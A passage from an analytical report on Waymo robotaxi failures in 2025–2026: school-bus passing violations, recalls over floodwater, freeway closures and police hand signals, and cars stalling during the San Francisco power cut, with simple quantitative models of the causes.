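On 5 November, the day the rollout began, Waymo wrote to Austin ISD that software updates were in place to resolve the issue. The district counted five more violations after that letter. In one, a car drove past a stopped bus moments after a student crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. Austin ISD's lawyers replied on 20 November in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) that the updates were "clearly not working as intended" and demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo declined to suspend service and maintained that its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

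Those five violations are weaker evidence against the fix than the district's lawyers suggested. The last was on 14 November, three days before the hotfix reached every car, so all five may have involved cars with the old software. Waymo's letter was premature, but the violations don't show whether the fix worked.

The later violations are much more damaging. Austin ISD knew of a 20th by 5 December, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*, and recorded others on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, bringing its count to 24. The district also reported one on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB is investigating another from 25 March, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

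Before the fix, the district recorded about 1.5 violations a week. Between 17 November and 14 January, a little over eight weeks, it recorded about six in total. At the old rate there would have been about 12, or nine excluding two weeks of winter holiday. Waymo's claim of "material improvement" is plausible, although the numbers are small and not adjusted for how many buses the cars met. This is what one would expect if the hotfix removed one cause and left others.

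One of the remaining causes may have been trouble recognising the signals themselves. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that in early December, Austin ISD lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. Waymo said it was working with the district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". It would need such data if its cars sometimes failed to register that a bus's lights were flashing, but hardly to correct how they ranked two rules.

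Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said another two or three violations followed the test. He said the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, and some didn't stop at all before reaching it. The defect Waymo described in its recall involved only cars that were stopped or stopping, so it fits cars that paused and then continued, but not any that never slowed down.

### The wrong answer of 12 January 2026

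The preliminary account of the 12 January violation in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) lets readers separate the software's part in the failure from the remote assistant's.

At 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight and on a dry road, the bus had stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The empty Waymo car was heading east in the left through-lane and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.

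The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car then passed in the other eastbound lane before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind the Waymo followed. In all, the Waymo car and five other vehicles passed the bus.

The agent answered a factual question incorrectly, and the NTSB has not yet explained why. Perhaps the agent had a poor view of the lights, or took the moving traffic as a sign that the bus wasn't loading. The wording of the prompt may also have contributed. It asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, and an agent who thinks the answer to either question is no will give the same response.

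Before the agent answered, the software had already failed to recognize on its own, in good light, that the strobing lights and two extended stop arms were active signals. This was a cautious perception failure, since the car stopped correctly, waited and sent a query.

The more serious weakness was a design that let one mistaken answer release the car even though the stop arms were probably in view of its own cameras. Waymo could have had the software check the answer against its own detections or request a second opinion. The November hotfix did not protect against this error, because once the software registered that there were no active signals, it would not keep the car waiting, however it ranked the two rules.

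Forty days before the incident, NHTSA investigators had asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria by which the software or a remote agent decides that a car may proceed (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). They also asked how the company designs changes to the interface its agents use.

### How often human drivers pass school buses

Human drivers often break this law too. By mid-January, Austin ISD had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles of all kinds, so Waymo's 24 made up about 0.3% of the total. School Transportation News reports that the district recorded 10,000 to 12,000 violations annually before it installed its current cameras on all 519 buses in 2024, and now records a little over 7,000. The real drop is probably smaller, because NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos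 show* reports more than 6,700 citations mailed since August 2025, which suggests that the 7,000 covers only about half a school year.

Waymo's share of the violations doesn't show whether its cars do better or worse than human drivers, because they are also a small share of Austin's traffic. A fair comparison requires knowing how many times each group encountered a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle in its fleet had encountered one.

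Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told Fox 7 Austin that about 98% of the people who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second, whereas Waymo kept getting them. This comparison is unfair to Waymo as a measure of how often its cars offend, because the company is the registered owner of a whole fleet, and many of its cars may have only one violation each. But Pickford has a point about learning. Waymo can correct every car with one update, while a fine corrects one driver at most, so it is reasonable to expect the violations to stop once the company knows about them.

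Waymo usually replies that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do, but that figure doesn't measure how the cars behave around school buses. In the recall report, Waymo pointed out that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That ability reduces the danger, especially at low speed. The stopping-distance formula given earlier, with the same half-second delay and hard braking, gives about 1.5 m for a car at 5 mph and about 25 m at 35 mph, the speed limit on East Oltorf Street.

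The lack of collisions is limited evidence of safety, because even a careless driver would probably get past a few dozen buses without hitting anyone. Drivers in Austin passed stopped school buses thousands of times in one autumn, while vehicles other than the buses killed fewer than four children a year near school buses nationwide.

### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles and closed its original investigation. A recall query examines whether the remedy in an earlier recall was adequate. NHTSA can then demand a new or wider recall, but opening a query does not mean it has found that the remedy failed. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*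 (2026), and the agency wants to know what caused them.

It is hard to tell how bad this is because NHTSA treats the total as confidential. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the opening document lists only eight citations from Austin. By early December 2025, the Austin and Atlanta school districts had made public 25 cases from before the remedy date, more than the later cases known from Austin. NHTSA is presumably counting many incidents that never led to a citation. Its information request defined the behaviour broadly enough to include passing a bus that was only starting to extend its stop arm.

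The time periods also differ in length, with about two months between the wide deployment of the August release and the end of the hotfix rollout, and nearly a year between the remedy date and the query. Having most incidents after the fix is therefore consistent with a lower rate, but it contradicts Waymo's assurance in November 2025 that the updates had resolved the issue.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. This is more encouraging than the winter figures because it covers the end of one school year and the start of the next. But a car gets a citation only if somebody records the violation and an authority acts on it. Other districts may not have cameras on all their buses, as Austin does, and the first event in Waymo's chronology produced no citation.

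EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* reports that Waymo also said it would answer NHTSA's questions and that it favoured further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to automated driving software. The existing procedure fits such software awkwardly. The recall describes a hotfix from November 2025, but Waymo regularly updates its cars' software, so NHTSA is probably judging a remedy that later releases have already changed.

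## Waymo in closed lanes, floodwater and police-directed traffic, 2026

Between May and November 2026, Waymo filed four more recalls with NHTSA. One covered flooded roads, two covered closed freeway lanes, and one covered junctions where police direct traffic by hand. Waymo had attributed the defect in its December 2025 school bus recall to a conflict between two rules. The 2026 recalls involved similar conflicts, as well as closures that the software failed to recognise and an instruction that it failed to retain.

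### Floodwater in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept it away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

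The perception software had detected the hazard, so the failure was in the planner, which slowed the car instead of stopping it. Slowing down helps with most uncertain hazards, because it gives the sensors more time and makes any collision less severe, but it helps much less with deep water, which can float even a slow car. Cameras and lidar also detect mainly the water's surface, so getting closer may reveal little more about its depth.

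Stopping is also risky because a car behind may hit the stopped car. Waymo described the defect as limited to "higher speed roadways", which suggests that the software gave this risk more weight there. But driving into a flood is far worse. If it is 100 times as bad as stopping for a harmless puddle, the car should stop whenever the chance that the water is too deep exceeds about 1%.

On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads with a high risk of flooding. These limits narrowed the cars' operational design domain, the conditions in which they are designed to drive, but did not change what a car does when it meets water. Four days later, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that Waymo had not yet supplied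 a final remedy and required an amended report.

Later that month, another empty Waymo car stopped in floodwater in Atlanta, KJZZ (2026) reported. By 21 May, Waymo had suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather, according to SFist (2026). The April limits could work only if Waymo correctly predicted where water would collect. They also applied only to faster roads, so the Atlanta car may have been on a street they did not cover.

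### Closed freeways in Phoenix and the Bay Area

Waymo began offering freeway trips to the public in November 2025. On 11 April 2026 one of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway works in Phoenix, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars had not recognised the signs, so these were missed detections. An internal committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures.

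On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking off a neighbouring lane and into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction, wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the construction lanes (a reasoning error), or both.

Waymo did not name the other hazards, but such a ranking could send a car through a row of cones. A closed lane often has no traffic, while a car that brakes hard in an open lane may bring a lorry behind it dangerously close. If the planner gives the closure too little weight, it can rate the closed lane as the safest place on the road.

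One passenger's account suggests more of a failure of recognition. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, Elliot Slade described a May trip from San Mateo to San Francisco. He said lanes were merging and he could see construction signs, lights and police ahead, but the car sped up. Police chased it through the construction zone before it left the freeway and entered a residential neighbourhood. Software that had recognised the construction zone would have had little reason to accelerate.

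None of the 13 entries caused a collision or injury, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*. The entries were still dangerous, because people work on foot in closed lanes and do not expect traffic there. A car at 65 mph needs about 75 m to stop, three times as far as at 35 mph, with the half-second delay and hard braking assumed earlier.

The entries also happened on just three dates. Waymo's cars run nearly the same software, so when one car misreads a closure, others are likely to misread it too until somebody intervenes. The number of entries therefore overstates the number of distinct failures, but it shows how quickly a fleet can repeat the same failure.

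Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise freeway works more reliably and prioritise them over other hazards. It also slowed the car whenever it detected a possible construction zone. Waymo also improved how it identified planned closures in advance and gave remote assistance staff more ability to help a car that had entered one.

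Installation began on 16 June and finished on 29 June. Waymo started to resume freeway operations on 25 June and reopened freeway routes to the public on 29 July, beginning in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). Gizmodo reported that Waymo said its return would include areas with construction.

### Eleven more entries and a ban in California

Closed-lane incidents continued after the June remedy. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the recall documents that Waymo counted eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo again reported no collisions or injuries.

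Two incidents drew the California DMV's attention. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles on Interstate 280, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

The patrol vehicles were running a traffic break, also called a rolling roadblock. In a traffic break, one or more police cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that crews can clear debris or a crash ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The Waymo car briefly used the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The car seems to have detected the police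 vehicles, since it steered around them, but to have treated them as slow traffic.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said these operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" and that the latest incidents came after restrictions and corrective measures adopted in response to the incidents of 18 May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). To regain access, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported.

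Waymo then halted driverless freeway trips in its other freeway markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Its cars kept carrying passengers on surface streets, and the company said it would keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. On 19 November, Waymo filed recall 26E086, covering 4,488 vehicles. The only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways while it develops a permanent one.

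As with the school buses, the absence of collisions is weak evidence of safety. Waymo's two freeway recalls cover 24 entries. If each entry independently had a 10% chance of leading to a collision, there would still be about an 8% chance of no collisions in 24 entries. Because the entries were clustered at a few sites, they provide even weaker evidence than 24 independent cases would.

It is harder to judge whether the June software reduced the problem. Waymo counted 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The pace is similar, but the rate per closure may have fallen if the cars were meeting more closures by the autumn. The software may also have worked well over the summer but less well on closures the cars met later. The autumn entries show that it did not fix the defect.

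### An officer out of sight

Waymo filed recall 26E087 on the same day, following a crash on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports that the car stopped at an officer's signal, but crossing traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

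The car had detected the officer, interpreted the signal correctly and obeyed it, but it no longer applied the instruction once the officer was out of view. An order to stop remains in force until the officer lifts it, even if the driver can no longer see the officer.

Engineers can handle this by treating the officer's order as a hidden state, a fact that the sensors cannot always observe directly. The software estimates the probability of each possible order and updates these estimates when new evidence arrives. While the officer is out of view, the estimates should change only as fast as officers tend to change their orders.

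Suppose officers release a line of traffic after 30 seconds on average, and that a release is equally likely at every moment. In each short interval dt, the chance of a release is dt/30, so the probability P that the order still stands falls at the rate dP/dt = −P/30. If the car was certain of the order when it lost sight of the officer, then t seconds later

P = e^(−t/30)

When the officer has been out of sight for 5 seconds, the probability that the order still stands is about 85%. It falls to 72% after 10 seconds and 37% after 30. Software that considers only what is visible now would in effect set the probability to zero as soon as a lorry passed in front of the officer.

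The traffic that hid the officer is also evidence that the order still stood, because it was crossing the car's path and an officer usually holds one road while releasing the other. If crossing traffic is ten times as likely while the order stands as after its release, seeing it raises the probability that the order stands from 85% to about 98%. The gap that followed is evidence of a release, because the officer might have stopped the cross traffic to let the car go. Even if such a gap is twice as likely after a release, the probability falls only to about 96%.

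The threshold for moving depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If driving against an order is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should move only when the probability that the order still stands is below about 1%. Under the simple formula, the probability takes about 138 seconds to fall that low. In practice, the officer would probably come back into view long before then, and the car could ask remote assistance if the order's status were still unclear. Because the probability gradually falls, the car also won't wait forever for an officer who has left.

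The assumption of a constant release rate is crude because it makes an officer as likely to release traffic one second after stopping it as a minute later. Officers usually hold each road long enough for a group of cars to cross. A better model would treat the stop order as almost certain to still apply in the first few seconds and less certain later.

The vehicle behind the obstruction was also hidden. The car could see only part of the junction, and that part looked clear. An officer standing in the middle can often see more, which is one reason to obey an order to stop even when the way ahead looks empty.

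Failures of memory also contributed to the Tempe and San Francisco crashes, where Uber's software discarded Herzberg's past positions and Cruise's lost track of the woman under the car. When an object briefly disappears from view, tracking software can keep its track and estimate where it has moved. But the software could keep tracking a police officer and still lose the officer's order if it reads the hand signal afresh from each camera image. The safer design stores the order separately and cancels it only after a new signal or a long enough wait.

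Waymo began sending out an update for hand signals in mid-September and finished on 6 November, almost six months after the crash. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the update is meant to improve how the cars respond to manual commands from police and other emergency staff at junctions. Limits after the San Antonio flood came the same day. The hand-signal update may have taken longer partly because police can start directing traffic at almost any junction without notice, while Waymo can block freeways on a map and avoid some roads in heavy rain.

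### Fixing one scenario at a time

Three of Waymo's fixes in 2026 had a fairly clear test because its cars soon faced the same kind of situation again. The June software also included a fourth fix, which changed how the cars respond to emergency vehicles.

| Fix | What it covered | Next known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Flood limits, 20 April | Faster roads at times and places with a high flood risk | A car stops in floodwater in Atlanta in May |
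| Measures after the Phoenix entries, April to May | Awareness of freeway closures and response to them | Seven cars drive between cones in the Bay Area on 18 May |
| Freeway software, fully installed by 29 June | Recognition, ranking and speed in construction zones | Eleven closed-lane incidents from 1 October to 9 November |
| Emergency-vehicle response in the same software | Emergency vehicles when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone | A car tries to pass a police traffic break on 6 November |

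The last row is the clearest example of a fix that was too narrow. Waymo told NHTSA that the improved response applied when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A traffic break can happen on an ordinary stretch of freeway with no cones or signs, so the improved response may never have been triggered on Interstate 280. Yet the car should behave in much the same way in both situations, by slowing down and staying behind the flashing lights.

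A simple model shows why this approach makes slow progress. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of unusual scene, and the kth most common kind causes failures at a rate proportional to 1/k. Fixing the 10 most common kinds removes about 30% of failures, fixing the top 100 removes 53%, and fixing the top 1,000 still leaves almost a quarter. Nobody knows the real distribution, but any with a long tail of rare scenes has the same pattern.

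Fleet growth makes it harder to reduce the total number of failures. The November 2026 recalls cover about 46% more vehicles than the school bus recall. If each car drives as much as before, failures per mile must fall by about a third to keep the total constant.

Narrow fixes can work when the hazard looks much the same everywhere. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* reports that Waymo's cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers at least seven times at low speed between 2022 and 2024, and that the company finished installing an update in December 2024. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) notes that an earlier recall dealt with poles. None of the four recalls in 2026 involved either type of object. A chain across a driveway looks much the same in Phoenix and San Francisco, but road crews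 can close a freeway with many different arrangements of signs, cones, trucks or police cars.

Hogan expects Waymo to work through such cases as they arise, "recall by recall", much as people learn to drive. His own experience is evidence against that comparison. He did not recognise his first traffic break, but he saw police cars swerving with their lights on and stayed behind them. He applied a general understanding of police behaviour to an unfamiliar scene, which Waymo's car failed to do on Interstate 280.

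A fix is more likely to carry over to new situations if it changes the underlying mechanism. Slowing down whenever the car might be in a construction zone partly does this, because it doesn't depend on recognising a particular layout. Storing police orders could likewise help the car respond to a construction worker holding a stop sign or a crossing guard outside a school. Waymo could test this by hiding the person giving the signal behind a bus, a van and a group of pedestrians at junctions that engineers had not used to develop the update. The fix has not generalised if the car waits only in a replay of the 8 May crash.

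Removing a situation from the operational design domain is more dependable, provided its boundary is easy to identify. Freeways stay in the same place, so banning them should prevent all freeway incursions. The same approach did not keep every car out of floodwater, because flood locations change with the weather and Waymo had to predict them.

### Waymo's account of its recalls

Waymo presents its recalls as a normal part of improving its software. A spokesperson called the two recalls in November "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. The company described an earlier recall similarly in *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), which concerned two minor incidents in Phoenix. It said it had filed that recall after consulting NHTSA and conducting its own review of the incidents,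 and that its whole fleet already had the new software.

Waymo considered the flood problem serious enough to restrict its fleet within a day, and it says it told state and federal regulators about the freeway problem in the spring. The number of recalls alone is a poor measure of danger, because a company that looked less hard for defects might file fewer.

Waymo's recall was "voluntary" only in the sense that NHTSA did not order it. Federal law requires a manufacturer to notify NHTSA once it decides in good faith that its product has a safety defect, even if it has already fixed the defect.

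Waymo also called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. That is hard to accept after 24 entries in seven months and two sets of corrective measures. Waymo has said before that a recall means it intends to fix the software, not that it will take its cars off the road. Since November, though, it has dealt with closed freeway lanes by keeping its driverless cars off freeways altogether.

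## Waymo in the San Francisco power cut, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, many Waymo cars in San Francisco stopped when they should have driven on, the reverse of the error in the school bus, flood and freeway cases. A substation fire had cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers in the city (Fortune, 2025), and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote human first, and when too many requests came in at once, the answers were slow and cars waited in the road.

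### From noon to the suspension of service

The fullest account is Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the state's robotaxi passenger services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the area without power. For the first few hours, they had no notable trouble with the unlit traffic lights. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number, and some cars stayed at junctions waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

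At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo staff gave two reasons for suspending service late, according to The Voice of San Francisco. They said PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic, and Waymo's protocol was to let passengers finish their trips.

Waymo's cars remained on the streets for a time after the company suspended the service. The city received most of its reports of trouble between 6 and 8 p.m., probably in part because even an empty car has to cross junctions with unlit traffic lights to reach a depot.

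The CPUC counts a "stoppage event" when a car stops for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593 of these in the affected area, roughly two per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, both mistook the number of stops for the number of cars and reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars.

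The 1,593 stops each lasted at least two minutes, which adds up to at least 53 hours of stationary cars. Waymo points out that some of these stops had ordinary causes, such as traffic jams. The CPUC had asked how long the stoppages lasted, but Waymo's public answer gave no durations.

### Why the cars asked for confirmation

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment. It was still using them when its fleet was much larger. Each car was designed to wait for an agent to handle its request, so that it would not enter the junction wrongly.

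This caution makes sense for one car on an ordinary day. Suppose the software misreads a working signal as dark once in 10,000 approaches, and one signal in 10,000 really is out. About half of all dark readings are then mistakes, and a car that acts on one may run a red light. But if a power cut puts out nine signals in ten across a district, only about one dark reading in 90,000 is a mistake. The human check then prevents very few errors, even though all the cars request it.

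A car can't distinguish these two situations using only its own camera images. It needs to know that the district has lost power, or that hundreds of other cars are also reporting dark signals. Waymo had those reports in its own request queue.

Some uncertainty would have remained, because police were directing traffic by hand at some junctions and human drivers may not take turns properly at a dark signal. An agent can help in these situations, but doing so probably takes longer than confirming that a light is out.

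### How the backlog grew

The number of staff needed is the rate of requests multiplied by the time each answer takes. If 800 cars each meet a dark traffic signal every three minutes and send a request each time, staff receive about 4.4 requests per second (800/180). If each answer takes 20 seconds, about 89 staff are constantly busy.

With fewer staff, the queue grows, but not forever, because a car that is waiting sends no new requests. Suppose N people are answering, where N is below 89. Together they finish N/20 requests per second, so each of the 800 cars gets an answer once every 16,000/N seconds. Driving and being answered take up 180 of those seconds, and the car spends the rest waiting:

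W = 16,000/N − 180

| Staff answering | Average wait before an agent responds | Cars stationary at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 89 | Almost none | About 90 |
| 70 | 49 seconds | 240 |
| 35 | 4.6 minutes | 520 |
| 20 | 10.3 minutes | 640 |

Cutting the staff from 70 to 35 makes the wait more than five times as long. Requests come in bunches, not evenly as the formula assumes, so some cars would wait even with 89 people answering.

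In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Staffing on the night of the power cut may have been different. The agents also had to help cars in other cities, and not every agent could take every request. Waymo matches each request with an agent certified for that type of task, according to its letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026).

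The example probably exaggerates how often the cars sent requests. If all 7,000 crossings took place in the six hours after noon, they averaged one every three seconds. At 20 seconds per answer, six or seven people could have handled that, even if the cars had sent a request at every crossing. This average understates the evening peak and leaves out cars stuck in the queue. Still, the estimate is low enough to suggest that answers took much longer than 20 seconds, or that few agents were available for this kind of request. Waymo keeps its ratio of agents to cars confidential, so outsiders can't tell which.

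Stalled cars could also create more work for the agents, because a car waiting at a junction blocks the vehicles behind it, and any Waymo car among them may trigger another help request. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so that clearing a street could mean moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car as a separate case.

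Waymo designs its cars to find a safe place to pull over if they lose a stable connection to remote assistance. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some cars may have lost their connection. But Waymo blamed the volume of requests for remote assistance. A car waiting for a response still has a working connection, so this safeguard may never have been triggered. A time limit on waiting, after which the car crossed carefully or pulled over, would have covered both lost connections and slow responses.

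### The cost of waiting

SFMTA filed *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) on behalf of itself and the city's fire, police and emergency departments. The filing identifies 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The agency cautions that its staff were too busy to record everything and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

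At 5:14 p.m. the city dispatched an ambulance that met a disabled Waymo car on its way and arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:32 p.m. firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue. The first crew arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo car fully blocked the avenue and held up another unit. A dispatcher called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:43 p.m. and was still on hold ten minutes later. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that by then Mayor Daniel Lurie had texted Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire engine. Stalled Waymo cars also blocked public transport vehicles in seven of the 42 incidents, delaying one by 41 minutes.

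Waymo's hotline also backed up during the power cut. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The same dispatchers were answering 911 calls, which were about 40% above the daily average.

A car that mistakes a red light for a dark one could also pull out in front of fast traffic and cause a fatal crash. But a car that treats the junction as a four-way stop halts first, crosses slowly and keeps watching for other vehicles. Waymo said its cars had made the 7,000 crossings without incident. If the crossings were independent, the true incident rate is probably below about one in 2,300 by a standard statistical rule, although a human agent had approved some of the crossings. Agents also make mistakes, and three weeks later one gave a wrong answer about a school bus in Austin.

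When a single car waits briefly, it causes little disruption and guards against a rare but serious crash. The disruption grows steeply when hundreds of cars wait at once, because an ambulance can get around one stationary car but perhaps not a street full of them. It also depends on where the cars stop. Fortune described some that stopped in the middle of junctions, where other drivers had to swerve around them. A car that pulled over before asking for help would lose little and block much less traffic.

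### Correlated failure

When one cause makes many machines fail together, engineers call it a correlated failure. Waymo's cars run the same software and request confirmation from the same remote staff, so the power cut affected all of them in the same way. Human drivers also make many mistakes at dark signals, but their mistakes vary, and they don't need remote confirmation before moving.

The average time each car spends stuck doesn't show whether many cars get stuck at once. If each of 829 cars is stuck 1% of the time, independently of the others, about eight are stuck at any moment, and rarely more than 17. A city can cope with that. If one shared cause stops them all together, the rate per car is still 1%, but all 829 are stuck at once for a total of more than three days a year.

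At the March hearing, Waymo cited an 88% reduction in crashes causing serious injury or worse, compared with human drivers in San Francisco. Even if accurate, a per-mile crash rate doesn't measure the harm from cars stuck during the power cut, because a car can delay an ambulance without crashing. More useful measures would be the largest number of cars stuck at once and how long Waymo takes to clear them.

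The best documented fleet-wide stoppage of 2026 happened in Wuhan, in central China, on 31 March. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global (2026). Reuters reported that a traffic officer put the number at 100 or more. Some stopped on elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). Passengers could open the doors, but some hesitated to get out. Police reported no injuries, although *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

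According to EVMagz, Wuhan's police suspected a system failure, and Apollo Go's customer service blamed network problems. The effect on the streets was much the same as in San Francisco, but if they were right, the cause was different. In San Francisco, the cars and their connection mostly worked, but there was too little human attention available.

### What regulators asked and what Waymo changed

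In January 2026 the CPUC asked Waymo how many cars had stopped, for how long and why, and what it had done to prevent a repeat. Waymo at first claimed the stoppage data were confidential. Mason (2026), in *E-mail Ruling Party Responses to Questions from January 6, 2026 E-mail Ruling*, then required any company seeking confidentiality to file a motion with detailed facts to support it. Waymo voluntarily released the total on 30 January but reserved the right to withhold such data in future. Secrecy about remote staff is common in the industry, and all seven companies questioned for the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* refused to disclose how often their staff step in.

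By the end of January, Waymo could mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars that context and reduces their requests for confirmation. It had also set up internal alerts for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. These changes address the cause better than extra staff would, since most of the confirmations were probably unnecessary. Waymo told the March hearing that it had also improved its staffing for major incidents, but it gave no numbers and would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into its software.

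San Francisco wanted a fix for dark signals, but it also asked the CPUC to require emergency plans that grow with the size of a company's fleet, and exercises with city agencies to test them. Waymo replied to the CPUC that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's new rules to address. A separate state law gave companies until 1 July 2026 to let first responders reach a human within 30 seconds. The law also provides for emergency exclusion zones.

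Three days after that deadline, Waymo cars stalled in San Francisco again. News Anyway's *San Francisco AV Regulations* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 people had come to the waterfront for the 4 July fireworks, and that the cars got stuck in the gridlock and trapped shuttle buses. CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week* reports that, according to city officials, tow trucks took hours to get through the same traffic. Data on which districts have lost power does not help cars deal with crowds. Lurie then urged the state to make companies prove, before they deploy at scale, that they can clear disabled cars quickly, reroute during emergencies, share live data with cities and handle surges in traffic.

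Waymo has since become quicker to take its cars off the road. After several stalled in heavy rain in November 2026, it paused its Bay Area service before the next storms arrived, according to *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Pausing early works for hazards that can be forecast, but an earthquake would strike while cars were already carrying passengers, and it could cut off the mobile network they use to request help. Koopman, who also analysed the Cruise crash, argues in *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) that after a mishandled blackout, regulators should demand proof that a company can handle an earthquake.

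## Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and at red lights

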